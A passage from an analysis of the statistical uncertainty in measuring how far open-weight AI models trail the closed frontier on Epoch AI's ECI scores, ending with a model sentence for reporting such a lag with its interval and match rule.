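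Five lags don't determine σ well. One belongs to Amazon's Ergo, which was the best American open-weight model but not the best overall. Without it, σ falls to 30 days and four records would be enough. The six completed waits in Epoch AI's May scores have a standard deviation of 57 days, and at that σ 14 records would be needed. Trend lines don't seem to help much. The lags of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 behind the ECI trend line have a standard deviation of 1.8 months, about the same as that of their lags between release dates.

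Open-weight models set a new record on the ECI about every 76 days from January 2025 to April 2026. At that pace, nine records take 22 months. Detecting a two-month change in the lag requires nine records from before the change and nine from after, or almost four years of data. Detecting a one-month change would require four times as many records, and the lag would surely have changed again by the time they were available.

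The formula also gives the smallest change that a given number of records can reliably detect. With three records in each period, the number in Epoch AI's five-month window, that is about 3.5 months. The largest change in the year-on-year table is 3.4 months.

Counting every developer's flagship models, not just the records, would supply more data. But the lags of those models are all measured against the same few closed releases, so they are correlated, and ten more such models would add less information than ten more records. Better benchmarks would reduce the part of σ that comes from noisy scores.

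### Reporting a lag

A report of a lag needs the period, the match rule, the dates, the interval, the number of releases behind it and the result under at least one other rule. For the four-month figure, all of that fits in one long sentence:

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the closed frontier on the ECI. The 90% interval is roughly two to six months, based on three new open-weight records. This estimate counts near-ties as matches and measures the lag from the release of the first closed model that the best open-weight model had not matched. Requiring an equal or higher score gives an average lag of six months.
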